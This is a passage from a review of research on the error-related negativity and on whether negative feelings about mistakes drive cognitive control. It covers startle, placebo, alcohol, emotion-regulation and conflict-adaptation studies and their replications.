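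In this design, a mistake brought a 50 percent chance of a very loud noise, so participants might have learned to brace themselves after errors because of the noise, not because errors are unpleasant. Two checks make this less likely. Correct responses right after an error carried the same 50 percent chance of noise, yet participants blinked no harder on those trials than on other correct ones. In another 36 people who did the task without noise, the ERN was about the same size (−3.3 microvolts, against −3.5 with noise). The checks are not conclusive, since an error is a much easier warning sign to learn than a correct response that follows an error. Hajcak and Foti suggested asking people how they felt about their errors with and without the noise.

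The correlation was also imprecise. With 31 people, a correlation of −0.38 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.03 to −0.65, so the true relationship could be anything from negligible to strong. Each student made about 23 errors on average, which left only nine or ten usable post-error blinks per person.

Hajcak's laboratory was the first to repeat the experiment. Riesel, Weinberg and colleagues (2013), in *Time Course of Error-Potentiated Startle and its Relationship to Error-Related Brain Activity*, tested 32 students and played the noise either 300 or 800 milliseconds after the response. Blinks were about 22 percent stronger after errors than after correct responses, and the difference was present at both delays. But the correlation between startle and the difference score (ERN minus CRN) was only −0.13 and not significant.

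The researchers then split the participants into two groups of 16 by the size of the difference score. The correlation with startle was −0.60 in the group with larger scores and −0.03 in the other, which suggests that the original finding holds when the difference score is large. The researchers had not planned the split and rightly advised caution, because with only 16 people in each group, the two correlations do not differ significantly.

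In the same data, Riesel and colleagues also found that the increase in startle correlated with the strength of slow EEG rhythms after errors, at 0.44 for theta (about 4 to 8 cycles per second) and 0.41 for delta (1.5 to 4). This result is harder to dismiss. The timing of these rhythms can vary from trial to trial, so the averaged wave may miss part of the brain's response to errors. But testing several measures also makes it more likely that one will correlate by chance.

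The second repetition was part of the Reproducibility Project, in which the Open Science Collaboration repeated published psychology experiments to see how many would give the same results. Lewis carried it out as her undergraduate thesis at Reed College, *An Open Science Electrophysiology Study of Anxiety and Error Monitoring* (2013). She calculated that she needed 42 participants but was able to test only 30. Errors again produced a clear ERN and a stronger startle. The correlation between the two was −0.28, which was not significant.

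Lewis also tried the split by ERN size and found a correlation of −0.64 among people with large ERNs. This apparent confirmation depended on one participant, who was almost three standard deviations from the average on both measures. Without that person, the correlation was close to zero.

FORRT's *Errors Are Aversive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as failed, but it also quotes the replicators' description of a "failure to replicate but with extremely similar results". The similar results matter as much as the failure. Even if the original correlation was accurate, a study with 30 people would have had only slightly more than a 50% chance of finding it significant.

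| Study | Participants | Stronger startle after errors | Correlation with the ERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hajcak and Foti | 31 | Yes | −0.38 |
| Riesel and colleagues | 32 | Yes | −0.13 (not significant) |
| Lewis | 30 | Yes | −0.28 (not significant) |

Roughly pooling the three correlations, weighted by sample size, gives −0.26, with a confidence interval from about −0.06 to −0.45. Variation in the ERN would then explain about 7 percent of the variance in startle. This estimate is probably too strong, because the original result attracted attention partly for being significant. The two later studies alone give about −0.20, and their combined interval includes zero. The true correlation is most likely weak, though it may be somewhat stronger than these figures suggest, because basing each person's score on so few blinks adds measurement error.

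A larger study, *Error-Related Brain Activity Is Related to Aversive Potentiation of the Startle Response* (Meyer, Hajcak and colleagues, 2017), measured the ERN in 155 children and then startled them with noise while they looked at pictures. Children with a larger ERN had a stronger startle during unpleasant pictures, such as vicious animals, but not during neutral or pleasant ones. This supports the idea that the ERN is larger in people who are more sensitive to threats. The result provides little evidence about how they react to mistakes, because the noise came during the pictures and not after errors.

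A much better test of the original claim is under way. #EEGManyLabs is an international network that repeats influential EEG experiments, including the door-guessing experiment that Paul and colleagues ran in 13 laboratories. *Revisiting Defensive Motivation and the Error-Related Negativity*, by Bland, Bradford and colleagues, describes the network's plan to repeat the startle experiment. Hajcak and Foti are among the co-authors. In a conference poster with the same title, Bland (2025) listed eight participating laboratories in five countries and two main predictions, that startle is stronger after errors and that a larger ERN goes with a larger increase in startle. As of early December 2026, the network does not appear to have published any results. On the existing evidence, the startle prediction is likely to succeed, but the ERN prediction could easily succeed or fail.

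### Making errors cost more

If the ERN reflects how bad an error is, it should grow when the same error has worse consequences. Gehring's instructions to be accurate had already enlarged the wave, but better attention alone could explain that. A more convincing experiment would change the consequences of an error without changing how people perform.

Hajcak, Moser, Yeung and colleagues (2005), in *On the ERN and the significance of errors*, tried to do this in two ways. In the first experiment, a cue before each flanker trial showed participants whether a correct response was worth 5 points or 100. They believed the points would be converted to money, but everyone received five dollars. The ERN was larger for 100-point errors, and 17 of the 20 participants showed the difference. Accuracy and reaction times were almost identical on the two kinds of trial, with accuracy at 93.7 percent for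 100 points and 93.0 percent for 5.

In the second experiment, 18 students did the task twice, once with a research assistant sitting half a metre away, supposedly comparing their performance with that of other students, and once without an evaluator. The ERN was larger when they thought someone was judging them. In both experiments, the CRN stayed the same, so higher stakes did not enlarge every response. The P300, a wave that tends to grow with attention to a stimulus, did not change reliably either.

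These results are harder to explain with the conflict model than Gehring's are, because performance barely changed. But being watched may have had a small effect on performance. Participants made slightly fewer errors when someone was watching (29.9 on average, against 33.2), and a real difference of that size can easily fail to reach significance in a sample of 18.

The reinforcement-learning theory, by contrast, predicts the effect of points without referring to feelings. Suppose a participant expects to get 93 percent of trials right. She then expects to win an average of 93 points on a 100-point trial and 4.65 on a 5-point trial. If a slip reduces that expectation to zero, the prediction error δ is −93 on the 100-point trial and −4.65 on the 5-point trial. The ERN grew by far less than twentyfold, so the brain would have to compress such differences, but it was larger when more points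 were at stake, as the theory predicts.

The experiments therefore support the idea that people evaluate errors negatively, but not necessarily that they feel distressed by them. Hajcak and colleagues thought that costly errors might have been more distressing, but they did not report asking participants whether they were.

The effect of stakes has not been entirely consistent, even in small studies. Hajcak and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Pailing and Segalowitz rewarded some correct responses more than others in a four-choice task. Errors that forfeited a larger reward produced a larger ERN only in people with certain personality traits, not in the group as a whole.

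After her replication, Lewis had 27 of her participants continue with a points system and a 75-dollar prize for the best performer. Participants lost one point per error in one condition and two in the other, which also scored slow responses more strictly. They startled more strongly after errors in the stricter condition (15.9 microvolts, against 12.6), but the ERN did not change reliably. The increase in startle was not clearly specific to errors, so the stricter scoring may have made people more tense in general. Either way, the result counts against using the ERN to measure defensive reactions.

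General stress does not seem to enlarge the ERN either. In *The Association Between Experimentally Induced Stress, Performance Monitoring, and Response Inhibition*, Rodeback and colleagues (2020) gave 71 people either a social stress test or relaxation training. The average ERN was −0.3 microvolts in the stressed group and −0.6 in the relaxed group, not a reliable difference. The Pe was smaller in the stressed group. A large ERN is therefore not simply a sign of being in a bad state. This is compatible with the experiments on stakes, since people can be tense for reasons unrelated to their errors.

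Another #EEGManyLabs team plans to repeat both experiments from 2005. *Revisiting the link between error significance and the error-related negativity* (2026) describes replications with at least 126 participants each, more than six times as many as in the originals. For now, the effect of stakes is plausible and theoretically important, but the evidence for it is weaker than its frequent citation suggests.

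### Sorting words after an error

Affective priming is another way to test whether people evaluate an error negatively. Participants classify a word as positive or negative just after some other event, and they tend to classify negative words faster if the event was bad. They don't have to say anything about the event itself.

Aarts and colleagues applied this method to errors in two papers from 2012 and 2013. *Affective evaluation of errors and neural error processing in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Balzus, Jüres and colleagues, 2023) summarises the findings and describes its own version of the task. A white arrow appears and then changes colour. If it turns green and keeps its direction, the participant presses a key as quickly as possible. If it turns green and flips, or turns turquoise, the participant should not press anything. A word appears 300 milliseconds after each key press,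 and the participant sorts it as positive or negative with two other keys. The computer shows a red cross for a wrong first response only after the word has been sorted, so the effect on the sorting depends on the participant's own evaluation of the error.

In the experiments by Aarts and colleagues, people sorted negative words faster than positive ones after pressing the key when they shouldn't have. After fast correct responses, they sorted positive words faster. The general slowing that often follows errors can't explain why the effect depends on whether the word is positive or negative. People with a larger difference score also showed a larger priming effect.

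That correlation seemed to link the ERN directly to the evaluation of errors, but for the ERN alone it was only a trend, so part of the link may have come from brain activity on correct trials. The correlation was also across people, so it could not show whether a person evaluates an error more negatively when it produces a larger ERN.

Balzus and colleagues tested this in a preregistered study of 28 healthy adults and 28 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If the ERN reflects the evaluation of each error, negative words should have a larger advantage after errors with a larger ERN. Participants did sort negative words faster than positive ones after errors, but the researchers found no sign that this priming effect varied with the ERN from one error to the next. The effect was also weaker in the patients than in the healthy group, even though obsessive-compulsive disorder usually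 goes with a larger ERN.

This test could have missed a weak relationship, because a single trial of EEG is noisy and each person contributed only about 45 errors on average. Still, it was more direct than a correlation across people, and it gave no support to the idea that the ERN measures how bad an error seems.

The priming effect is good evidence that people evaluate their errors negatively, because it arises within a second or so of the error, without feedback or any instruction to judge their own performance. It is weaker evidence that errors feel bad. A person who mentally labels a response "wrong" might recognise negative words more easily simply because "wrong" is a negative concept, just as reading "flood" makes "storm" easier to recognise.

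### Asking people how errors feel

None of the measures so far can establish whether people feel anything unpleasant when they make a mistake. A blink can grow stronger without the person noticing, and the word task was designed to avoid self-report. The most relevant study from this period is by Spunt, Lieberman and colleagues (2012), who asked participants during the task how they felt.

Participants lay in a brain scanner and did a stop-signal task, in which people must sometimes cancel a response they have already begun when a signal appears. Failures to stop are frequent and obvious. At regular intervals, the participants rated their experience of the task, including how negative they felt. The dorsal ACC responded more strongly to errors at times when the same person reported more negative feelings. The link remained after the researchers controlled for how engaged the participants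 felt and for several measures of their performance.

This is the only evidence in the group that directly concerns felt distress, and it has the advantage of comparing people with themselves. It suggests that even a dull laboratory task can be unpleasant and that the ACC's response to errors is related to that unpleasantness. Meyer and colleagues cite the study, along with findings on startle, sweating and contraction of the frowning muscles, as evidence that errors are threatening.

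But it isn't evidence about the ERN in particular. The scanner measured changes in blood flow, which develop over several seconds, far too slowly to separate the ERN from the Pe or from any later emotional reaction. The ratings also covered stretches of the task, not single errors, so growing frustration might have made a person respond more strongly to errors. Finally, regular questions about feelings may have made participants pay more attention to them.

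### Why the two claims differ in strength

The claim that errors provoke negative evaluation and a defensive response is fairly well supported. Startle was stronger after errors in all three experiments, one of which came from an independent laboratory, and the word-sorting effect has appeared in several studies. The effects are modest and most participants were young adults, but neither finding has failed to replicate. The evidence that people also feel distressed is weaker, though presumably some people do mind making mistakes at least sometimes.

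The claim that a larger ERN means a worse reaction has much weaker support. Errors reliably produce both a brain wave and a defensive response, but the sizes of the two are barely related. This is common when one event causes two responses. Exercise speeds up nearly everyone's heart and makes nearly everyone sweat, but the person whose heart speeds up most need not be the one who sweats most, because each response also depends on other things, such as fitness or the temperature of the room. The size of a person's ERN likewise depends on the folds of the cortex, the thickness of the skull, how consistently the wave is timed and how well the person was concentrating.

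For the same reason, the startle experiments do not show that the ERN causes the defensive response. The brain might detect an error and then produce the ERN and the defensive response separately, or an unpleasant reaction might depend mainly on later processing, as the link between sweating and the Pe suggests. The stakes experiments are the most promising support for a link between the ERN and how bad an error is, because they compare each person with themselves and so avoid differences between people's skulls and cortical folds.

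## 2011 to 2022: the claim that negative affect drives correction, and its tests

By 2011, startle experiments and other evidence suggested that people react negatively to their own errors. Several researchers then went further and claimed that this reaction makes people concentrate harder and do better afterwards. Psychologists call the reaction negative affect, a term that covers anything from a momentary sense that something is bad to a full emotion such as fear.

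Even if errors cause negative affect, the affect may not cause the increase in control that follows an error, when people attend more closely or respond more carefully. If it does, a person who had no such reaction would not adjust. But if the error triggers the affect and the adjustment separately, removing the affect would leave the adjustment intact. Affect and adjustment occur together in both cases, and their sizes may be correlated. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to change the affect, keep everything else about the error the same, and see whether the adjustment changes.

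People begin to correct a slip so quickly that negative affect would have to arise almost instantly to start the correction. Affect could more plausibly cause later adjustments, such as slowing down or concentrating harder on the next trial.

### One region for pain, fear and control

Much of the enthusiasm for the causal claim came from brain imaging. According to an influential view from around 2000, the cingulate cortex has an emotional part at the front and a cognitive part further back. The cognitive part includes the region that probably helps to generate the ERN. *The Integration of Negative Affect, Pain, and Cognitive Control* (Shackman, Salomons and colleagues, 2011) tested this division by pooling 192 experiments with nearly 3,000 participants. Some experiments provoked fear, anger or disgust, some inflicted pain, and others used tasks that require control, such as the flanker task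 or the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in and ignore its meaning (for example, RED printed in green).

All three kinds of experiment consistently activated one area, the anterior midcingulate cortex. Experiments on negative emotion activated the supposedly cognitive part of the cingulate about as often as the emotional part. For experiments on pain, the odds of activating the cognitive part were nearly five times as high. These results showed that the old division of the cingulate into cognitive and emotional parts was too simple.

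The anatomy also fits a link between emotion and action. In monkeys, the corresponding area receives pain signals from the spinal cord and exchanges signals with the amygdala, which helps evaluate threats. The area also sends signals to regions that control movement and to the nerve cells that work the upper facial muscles, including the one used for frowning.

Shackman and colleagues proposed the adaptive control hypothesis to explain the overlap. It holds that the region uses information about possible punishment to select an action when the best course is uncertain. An animal that sees a predator may have to choose between fleeing and freezing, much as a participant in the flanker task has to choose between two keys, one of which is wrong. Shackman and colleagues' evidence includes an experiment in which monkeys with damage to this region were less reluctant than other monkeys to take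 food placed above a moving toy snake.

This hypothesis is weaker than the claim that affect drives correction. It implies that threats and pain engage control processes because they pose difficult choices, and that the region needs information about what might go badly. Neither point requires that an error feel unpleasant before control can increase. Shackman and colleagues also mention that Yeung and others suggested the signal that triggers control, such as the amount of conflict between responses, may be the computational basis of negative affect. If so, A and the trigger for C are the same event, and it makes little sense to ask which causes the other.

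### What shared brain activity can show

Inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is called reverse inference. The inference is weaker the more often the region is active when the process is absent. Suppose, for illustration, that a region is active in 80 percent of tasks that provoke negative affect and 60 percent of tasks that don't. If we initially give a new task a 50 percent chance of provoking negative affect, seeing the region active should raise our estimate only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57 percent, so the activity is very weak evidence of negative affect.

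The midcingulate cortex is active in so many tasks that its activity is a poor basis for this kind of inference. Shackman and colleagues cite another meta-analysis in which rewards activated it as consistently as punishments did. Its response to errors might therefore reflect how important an event is and have little to do with whether the event is bad.

The overlap is also coarse. The shared area had a volume of about 11.7 cubic centimetres, equal to a cube 2.3 centimetres wide, and was averaged across people whose brains fold differently. It could easily contain one group of cells that responds to pain and another that responds to conflict. Shackman and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't rule out such a separation, either between neurons or within individual people. In monkeys, cells that respond to an expected punishment are mixed with cells that respond to an expected reward,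 and some cells respond to both.

Other results suggest that at least some of the circuits are separate. *Limitations of cognitive control on emotional distraction* (2021) describes a brain-imaging study by Egner and colleagues in which a network at the side of the frontal lobes resolved non-emotional conflict, whereas the rostral ACC helped to resolve emotional conflict. The emotion in that study came from material that people had to ignore, not from their own mistakes, so the result doesn't directly contradict the adaptive control hypothesis. But *Neural Mechanisms of Adaptive Control in the Anterior Mid-Cingulate Cortex*, a 2025 conference poster by Yao, Liu and colleagues, still described the evidence for the hypothesis as limited. They set out to test it by scanning the same 23 adults during a threat of electric shock, a conflict task and painful heat.

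Even if affect and control involved exactly the same neurons, this overlap would not establish causation, because it would not show that the affect comes first or that control would fail without it.

### Emotion as the foundation of control

Inzlicht, Bartholow and Hirsh (2015), in *Emotional foundations of cognitive control*, made the causal claim explicitly, writing that emotion is "not an inert byproduct" of conflict. They started from the feedback loop that most theories of control share, which works much like a thermostat. A monitor compares the current state with a goal, and the system acts to reduce any difference. In their account, a conflict between the goal and what is happening produces brief negative affect, which draws attention to the conflict and provides the energy to resolve it.

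Inzlicht and colleagues limited this claim to integral emotion, which the task itself produces, such as a twinge of annoyance at pressing the wrong key. Incidental emotion comes from something else, such as a sad film before the experiment. They accepted that incidental emotion sometimes helps control, sometimes interferes with it and sometimes has no effect. Limiting the claim to integral emotion makes the theory harder to test, because experimenters can easily put people in a bad mood but can't easily change how a slip feels without also changing the slip.

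One argument for the theory is that an episode of control has the same parts as an emotional episode. In both, an event triggers a reaction in the body and face, the person may feel something, and an action follows. Conflict in tasks like the Stroop widens the pupils and tenses the frowning muscle, and people report anxiety and frustration during these tasks. But many of these changes also accompany plain effort. Working out a hard sum, for example, widens the pupils too. The resemblance makes the theory reasonable to consider, but it doesn't show that the emotional parts contribute to control.

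The theory also depends on what counts as affect. Inzlicht and colleagues define it as any state involving a judgement of "good for me" or "bad for me". They describe the affect in minor conflicts as a quick twinge that soon fades. If such a judgement alone is enough, the theory requires only negative evaluation, and a learning system with a negative prediction error would arguably qualify. But they also describe the core of emotion as a feeling of pleasure or displeasure. The claim that control depends on feeling displeasure is much stronger, and evidence for the weaker claim does not automatically support it.

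In *Well under control*, Kang and Chiu (2022) name the two competing views. According to the **affective-signalling hypothesis**, conflict is aversive and this aversiveness increases control. According to the **mere-experience hypothesis**, detecting the conflict is enough to increase control. The second view comes from the conflict-monitoring model, in which the amount of conflict adjusts control directly. Both hypotheses predict that control increases after conflict, but only the first predicts that reducing the negative affect will weaken the increase.

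### Blaming a pill

In 2012, Inzlicht and Al-Khindi tried to reduce the negative affect by giving people something else to blame it on. They borrowed the idea from experiments on misattribution, in which people mistake the source of their feelings. In a well-known 1970 experiment, people with insomnia took a sugar pill before bed. Those told it would make them anxious fell asleep faster than those told it would relax them, presumably because they could attribute their restlessness to the pill.

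Inzlicht and Al-Khindi gave all their participants a placebo described as a herbal supplement. They told one group that it could make them feel anxious and the control group that it had no such side effects. Everyone then did a go/no-go task, pressing a key for a frequent letter and holding back for a rarer one. If the ERN reflects how bad an error seems, it should shrink in people who can blame their unease on the supplement.

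The ERN was smaller in the group that could blame the supplement. *The misattribution of emotions and the error-related negativity* (Elkins-Brown, Saunders and Inzlicht, 2018) gives the original averages as −3.92 microvolts for that group and −6.52 for the control group. In a pilot study, the same procedure had led to lower anxiety after the task (1.97 against 2.29 on a four-point scale). Both groups wrongly pressed the key on about 47 percent of the no-go trials, so a difference in performance could not easily explain the difference in the ERN.

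This result looked like some of the best experimental evidence that the ERN is emotional, but it was never good evidence that affect drives correction. If unease helps people avoid mistakes, the group with less unease and a smaller ERN should have made more of them, and it didn't. Inzlicht and Al-Khindi did find that people with a larger difference score made fewer errors in the control group but not clearly in the other group. However, the two correlations did not differ significantly, so this contrast is weak evidence.

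Cano Rodilla, Beauducel and Leue (2016), in *Error-Related Negativity and the Misattribution of State-Anxiety Following Errors*, repeated the experiment in Bonn with 99 participants. They followed the published description and deliberately did not ask the original researchers for more details. Participants drank water with green colouring, and the misattribution group was told that it could cause tension, anxiety and a faster heartbeat. The ERN was almost the same in the two groups. A Bayesian comparison found the data about ten times more probable if there was no effect than if there was an effect like the one in the original study.

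Inzlicht's own laboratory then tried again in a registered report. Elkins-Brown and colleagues tested 79 people, using nearly the same materials as in 2012. Each person did the task twice, once after taking a sugar pill and once without it. The pill did not reduce the ERN. After the pill, the average ERN was slightly larger in the group that could blame it, but this difference was not reliable.

| Study | Participants | ERN when people could blame the placebo | ERN when they could not | Lower anxiety? |
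|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inzlicht and Al-Khindi | Fewer than 20 per group | −3.92 µV | −6.52 µV | Yes, in the pilot study |
| Cano Rodilla and colleagues | 99 | −2.76 µV | −3.05 µV | No |
| Elkins-Brown and colleagues | 79 | −5.68 µV | −3.94 µV | No |

The last column makes the results harder to interpret. Both replications included a manipulation check, which tests whether the procedure changed what it was supposed to change. Anxiety rose during the task in both studies, but it rose just as much in people who could blame the placebo, so the procedure failed to make them less upset. The affective theory predicts a smaller ERN only if people are less upset. If they are equally upset, it and every rival theory predict no difference in the ERN, so finding no difference doesn't count against the affective theory.

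The failed check does cast doubt on the original result, because two much larger studies could not reproduce even its first step, the reduction in anxiety. Elkins-Brown and colleagues calculated that the original experiment had only a 14 percent chance of detecting an ERN effect as small as the one they had planned for. They also admitted that in 2012 the laboratory could choose among analyses after seeing the data, and that the finding may have been a false positive. The most reasonable response is to set the 2012 result aside and return to roughly the uncertainty that preceded it, since the replications aren't evidence that the ERN is unemotional.

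The check also relied on people's ratings of their anxiety before and after the whole task, but the theory concerns reactions that may last less than a second. A placebo could in principle soften the reaction to each mistake without changing those ratings. Cano Rodilla and colleagues looked separately at the 23 people in the misattribution group who reported relatively little anxiety, in case the procedure had worked on them, and found no reduction in their ERN either. But these people may have been calmer to begin with.

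### Alcohol, and believing that one has drunk it

Alcohol reduces anxiety more reliably than telling people a story about a herbal supplement, and several experiments have found that it also reduces the ERN. In a 2012 study by Bartholow and colleagues, people who had drunk alcohol reported less negative affect and had a smaller ERN, as the affective account predicts.

Alcohol does more than relieve distress, however. *The effect of alcohol and placebo on post-error adjustments* (Bombeke, Schouppe and colleagues, 2013) describes earlier work in which intoxicated people were slower and less accurate on conflicting Stroop trials but not on matching ones. The conflict-monitoring theory can explain a smaller ERN without referring to distress, because anything that weakens processing of the stimulus should shrink the wave. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a drug that, unlike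 alcohol, relieves distress without affecting attention.

In two earlier experiments, mismatched stimuli slowed sober people less than usual after an error, and alcohol weakened this effect. Bombeke and colleagues also mention a study in which the anti-anxiety sedative lorazepam weakened the same effect but did not change post-error slowing. This finding fits the affective account, but lorazepam also makes people drowsy, which could explain it instead.

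Bombeke and colleagues' own experiment separated the chemical effects of alcohol from the effects of expecting alcohol. Forty-five men took part, in three groups of 15. One group drank vodka with orange juice and peppermint syrup, which hid the taste of the vodka. The placebo group drank only juice and syrup but was told that it contained alcohol, and when asked afterwards, all 15 men appeared to have believed this. The control group drank the same juice and syrup and knew that it contained no alcohol. The men then did a long Stroop task, with feedback after every response.

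| Group | Slowing after an error |
|---|---|
| Sober, and knew it | 80 ms |
| Sober, but believed they had drunk alcohol | 43 ms |
| Drunk | 39 ms |

Believing they were drunk seemed to reduce the men's slowing after mistakes nearly as much as being drunk did. The difference between the placebo and control groups just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057), and with 15 men per group the true difference could easily be smaller or larger. Bombeke and colleagues argued that people who think they are drunk expect to make mistakes, so a mistake surprises them less, catches less of their attention and delays them less. The three groups had similar error rates, so the explanation has to lie in what the men expected rather than in how often they erred.

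Another possible explanation, which Bombeke and colleagues did not pursue, is that the men may have minded their mistakes less because they thought they were drunk and so had an excuse, much like someone who can blame a herbal supplement. The experiment did not measure how the men felt about their errors, so it can't distinguish less surprise from less distress.

The slowing does not seem to have been useful. Across the three groups, the men got 12.2 percent of trials wrong after an error and 8.0 percent wrong after a correct response, and this difference did not vary reliably between groups. The control group slowed down twice as much as the others but gained no clear advantage in accuracy. This fits the view that much post-error slowing is a brief disruption. Vidal and colleagues cite evidence that the visual cortex responds less to a stimulus that appears soon after an error, as expected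 if the error has drawn attention away from the task. So even if the belief worked by making errors less upsetting, it shortened the delay without measurably harming self-correction.

### Regulating emotion before and during a task

Researchers can also ask people to change their emotions directly. The two best-studied methods are suppression, which means holding back a feeling and its outward signs, and reappraisal, which means thinking about a situation in a way that makes it less upsetting. Suppression takes effort and often does little to change the feeling, whereas reappraisal tends to work better.

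In *Suppression (but Not Reappraisal) Impairs Subsequent Error Detection*, Wang, Yang and Wang (2014) showed students in Shanghai nine minutes of *The Champ*, a film in which a boy watches his father die after a boxing match. One group suppressed its emotions, another took a detached and analytical attitude, and a control group only watched. All three groups then did a Stroop task, which the researchers presented as an unrelated study.

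| Group | Sadness after the film (1–4) | ERN | Errors on conflicting trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched normally | 3.33 | −6.26 µV | 8.9% |
| Suppressed | 3.25 | −1.93 µV | 12.5% |
| Reappraised | 2.63 | −5.61 µV | 8.4% |

The reappraisal group was the least sad, but its ERN was about the same size as the control group's. If less negative emotion meant a smaller ERN, the reappraisal group should have had the smallest. Instead, the suppression group did. It was as sad as the control group, but its ERN was less than a third of the size. Wang and colleagues concluded that suppression uses up a limited supply of self-control and leaves less for monitoring errors. That explanation has become doubtful because large replications of such depletion effects have found little or nothing. The ERN difference also needs to be replicated, since each group had only 15 or 16 people.

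In the same year, Hobson and colleagues found that reappraisal did reduce the ERN when people used it to dampen their negative emotions. The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Hobson's participants regulated their emotions during the task that produced the errors, so they may have changed how the errors themselves felt. Wang's participants regulated their reaction to a film that was already over. In Inzlicht and colleagues' terms, Hobson's study changed integral emotion and Wang's changed incidental emotion.

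Hobson's result is therefore more relevant to the theory, and Elkins-Brown and colleagues cite it among the evidence that the ERN is partly emotional. But telling people to stay detached from a task may also make them try less hard. People who care less about a task probably pay less attention to it, which alone could shrink the ERN.

### Cancelling the effect with a reward

Most tests of the affective-signalling hypothesis involve conflict on correct trials, which give researchers far more trials to study than mistakes do. The usual measure is conflict adaptation. Suppose mismatched letters in the flanker task slow people down by 70 milliseconds after a matched row but by only 50 after a mismatched one. The conflict on the previous trial has apparently made them concentrate harder, and the size of the adaptation is 20 milliseconds. According to the hypothesis, people adapt because the conflict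 was slightly unpleasant, so something pleasant right after it should cancel the adaptation.

*The role of affect and reward in the conflict-triggered adjustment* (Dreisbach and Fischer, 2012) reviews the early tests. In one experiment, van Steenbergen and colleagues randomly followed some flanker trials with a signal that the participant had gained or lost a small amount of money. When a gain followed a conflicting trial, the usual adaptation to conflict disappeared. In another experiment by the same group, sad or anxious participants adapted more than calm or happy ones. Whether the mood was agitated or quiet made no difference.

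These results are probably the most direct support for the hypothesis, because the gains were unrelated to how well people had done. But Stürmer and colleagues also presented random gains and losses, in a somewhat different conflict task, and found no effect on adaptation. When they instead rewarded people for their fastest responses, adaptation became stronger. Braem and colleagues likewise found stronger adaptation after earned rewards. The evidence on bad moods is also mixed, since Padmala and colleagues found that very unpleasant pictures between trials reduced adaptation.

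Dreisbach and Fischer suggest that a random gain is simply pleasant and offsets the unpleasantness of the conflict, whereas an earned reward confirms that a response was right and so strengthens it. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it doesn't explain why Stürmer's random gains had no effect. Braem and colleagues had predicted their result from a theory in which conflict produces a burst of arousal, which strengthens whatever connections between stimulus and response are active at the time. That theory doesn't require conflict to be unpleasant.

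Dreisbach and Fischer also describe their own experiment with number words in fonts that were easy or hard to read. A hard font slowed people down less if the previous word had also been hard to read, although no two responses were in competition. They took this to mean that mild unpleasantness can trigger an adjustment without conflict. The result could equally mean that people try harder after anything difficult, whether or not they dislike it.

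De Galan, Sellaro and colleagues (2014) looked at differences between people instead, in *Conflict adaptation is predicted by the cognitive, but not the affective alexithymia*. They gave students a questionnaire about alexithymia, a difficulty in experiencing or describing emotions. If affect drives the adjustment, people with stronger emotions should presumably adapt more. In the 55 students they analysed, scores for how strongly people experience emotions were almost unrelated to adaptation (r = −0.06). Students who had more trouble identifying and describing their feelings adapted less (r = −0.37).

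De Galan and colleagues concluded that people may need to interpret their affective signals to use them. But the questionnaire covers emotions in general, including how much people daydream, and reveals little about the brief negative feeling after a difficult trial. People who are good at analysing their feelings may also be good at analysing how a task is going. The result is therefore only weak, indirect evidence against the idea that stronger feelings produce more control.

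### Frowning at difficult trials

To test whether affect precedes an adjustment, experimenters need to measure affect without interrupting the task. One option is to record the electrical activity of the corrugator supercilii, the muscle that pulls the eyebrows together in a frown. This activity increases with unpleasant experiences, often too weakly to be visible. Lindström and colleagues (2013), in *In Your Face*, found that the risk of punishment increased both cognitive control and the activity of this muscle after errors. The two changes might be linked, or people may have taken the task more seriously when they could be punished.

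In *The face of control*, Berger, Mitschke and colleagues (2020) directly tested the link between negative affect and adaptation. In three experiments, they recorded activity in the frowning muscle while people did conflict tasks, and analysed only correct responses. If the affective-signalling hypothesis is right, the muscle should be more active after conflict, and people in whom it reacts more should adapt more on the next trial.

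The first prediction held in the first two experiments. The second prediction failed in the first experiment, where the muscle's reaction was unrelated to adaptation in 47 people. In the second experiment, which used a task with fewer alternative explanations for the adaptation, the correlation was in the predicted direction but only marginally significant.

The third experiment is the most informative. The researchers removed the feedback about performance, and the frowning muscle no longer reacted reliably to conflict. People still adapted, by 21 milliseconds, compared with 18 and 20 in the earlier experiments. If adaptation requires a negative reaction and the muscle's activity reflects that reaction, the adaptation should have disappeared too.

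A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the muscle is not a sensitive enough measure of feeling. A very weak negative feeling might change control without activating the muscle, and feedback may only have made the feeling strong enough to detect. This is possible, but it also weakens the first two experiments as evidence, because the frown would then reflect something the adjustment doesn't need. The frown is also ambiguous. People frown when they concentrate, as Darwin observed, and Berger and colleagues accept that the muscle's activity may reflect effort as well as unpleasantness.

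### Unpleasant pictures and changing demands

Kang and Chiu's study had a much larger sample than most studies in this area. Participants sorted photographs of people by age or by another feature, and often had to switch between the two rules. Switching takes extra time, but less when switches are frequent, because people learn to stay ready for them. Kang and Chiu treated this learned readiness as a form of control that adjusts to demand.

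In the first experiment, with data from 272 students, one group saw only pleasant photographs and the other only unpleasant ones. In the second, the pleasantness varied from picture to picture. Kang and Chiu reasoned that if switching prompts control because it is aversive, unpleasant pictures should make it more aversive and strengthen the adjustment. People adjusted to the frequency of switching in both experiments, but the pleasantness of the pictures made no reliable difference. In an unplanned analysis of the first experiment, unpleasant pictures did strengthen one kind of adjustment among the women, but this result needs to be tested in a new sample before anyone relies on it.

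They concluded that changes in demand are enough to cause the adjustment. Their results fit that conclusion but do not establish it, because the photographs produced incidental emotion, and the hypothesis concerns the unpleasantness of switching itself. Switching may have been mildly unpleasant in both groups, and this may have prompted control in both, with the photographs adding nothing. To show that changes in demand are enough, an experiment would have to remove that unpleasantness and find that people still adjust. Berger's third experiment comes closer to this test, but it relied on a facial muscle to tell whether the unpleasantness was gone.

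## 2000 to 2026: whether people who mind mistakes more monitor them better

If distress about errors makes error monitoring work, people who feel more of it should handle their mistakes better. Researchers can test this by comparing people who already differ in how much distress they feel. Since 2000 they have mostly studied anxious people, though more recently they have also studied people with narcissistic traits.

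Most of these studies focused on the size of the ERN, which does not show how well a person monitors errors. Someone with a large ERN could be excellent at correcting their own errors, or could be making extra effort that achieves nothing. We need to know whether anxious people deal with their errors better, as well as whether they have a larger ERN.

### Larger waves in people who worry

In 2000, William Gehring and two colleagues reported that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) had a larger ERN than healthy people in a Stroop task. People with OCD have intrusive thoughts and feel driven to repeat acts such as checking a lock. Many constantly doubt whether they have done something correctly, and an overactive response to errors seemed a natural explanation for this doubt.

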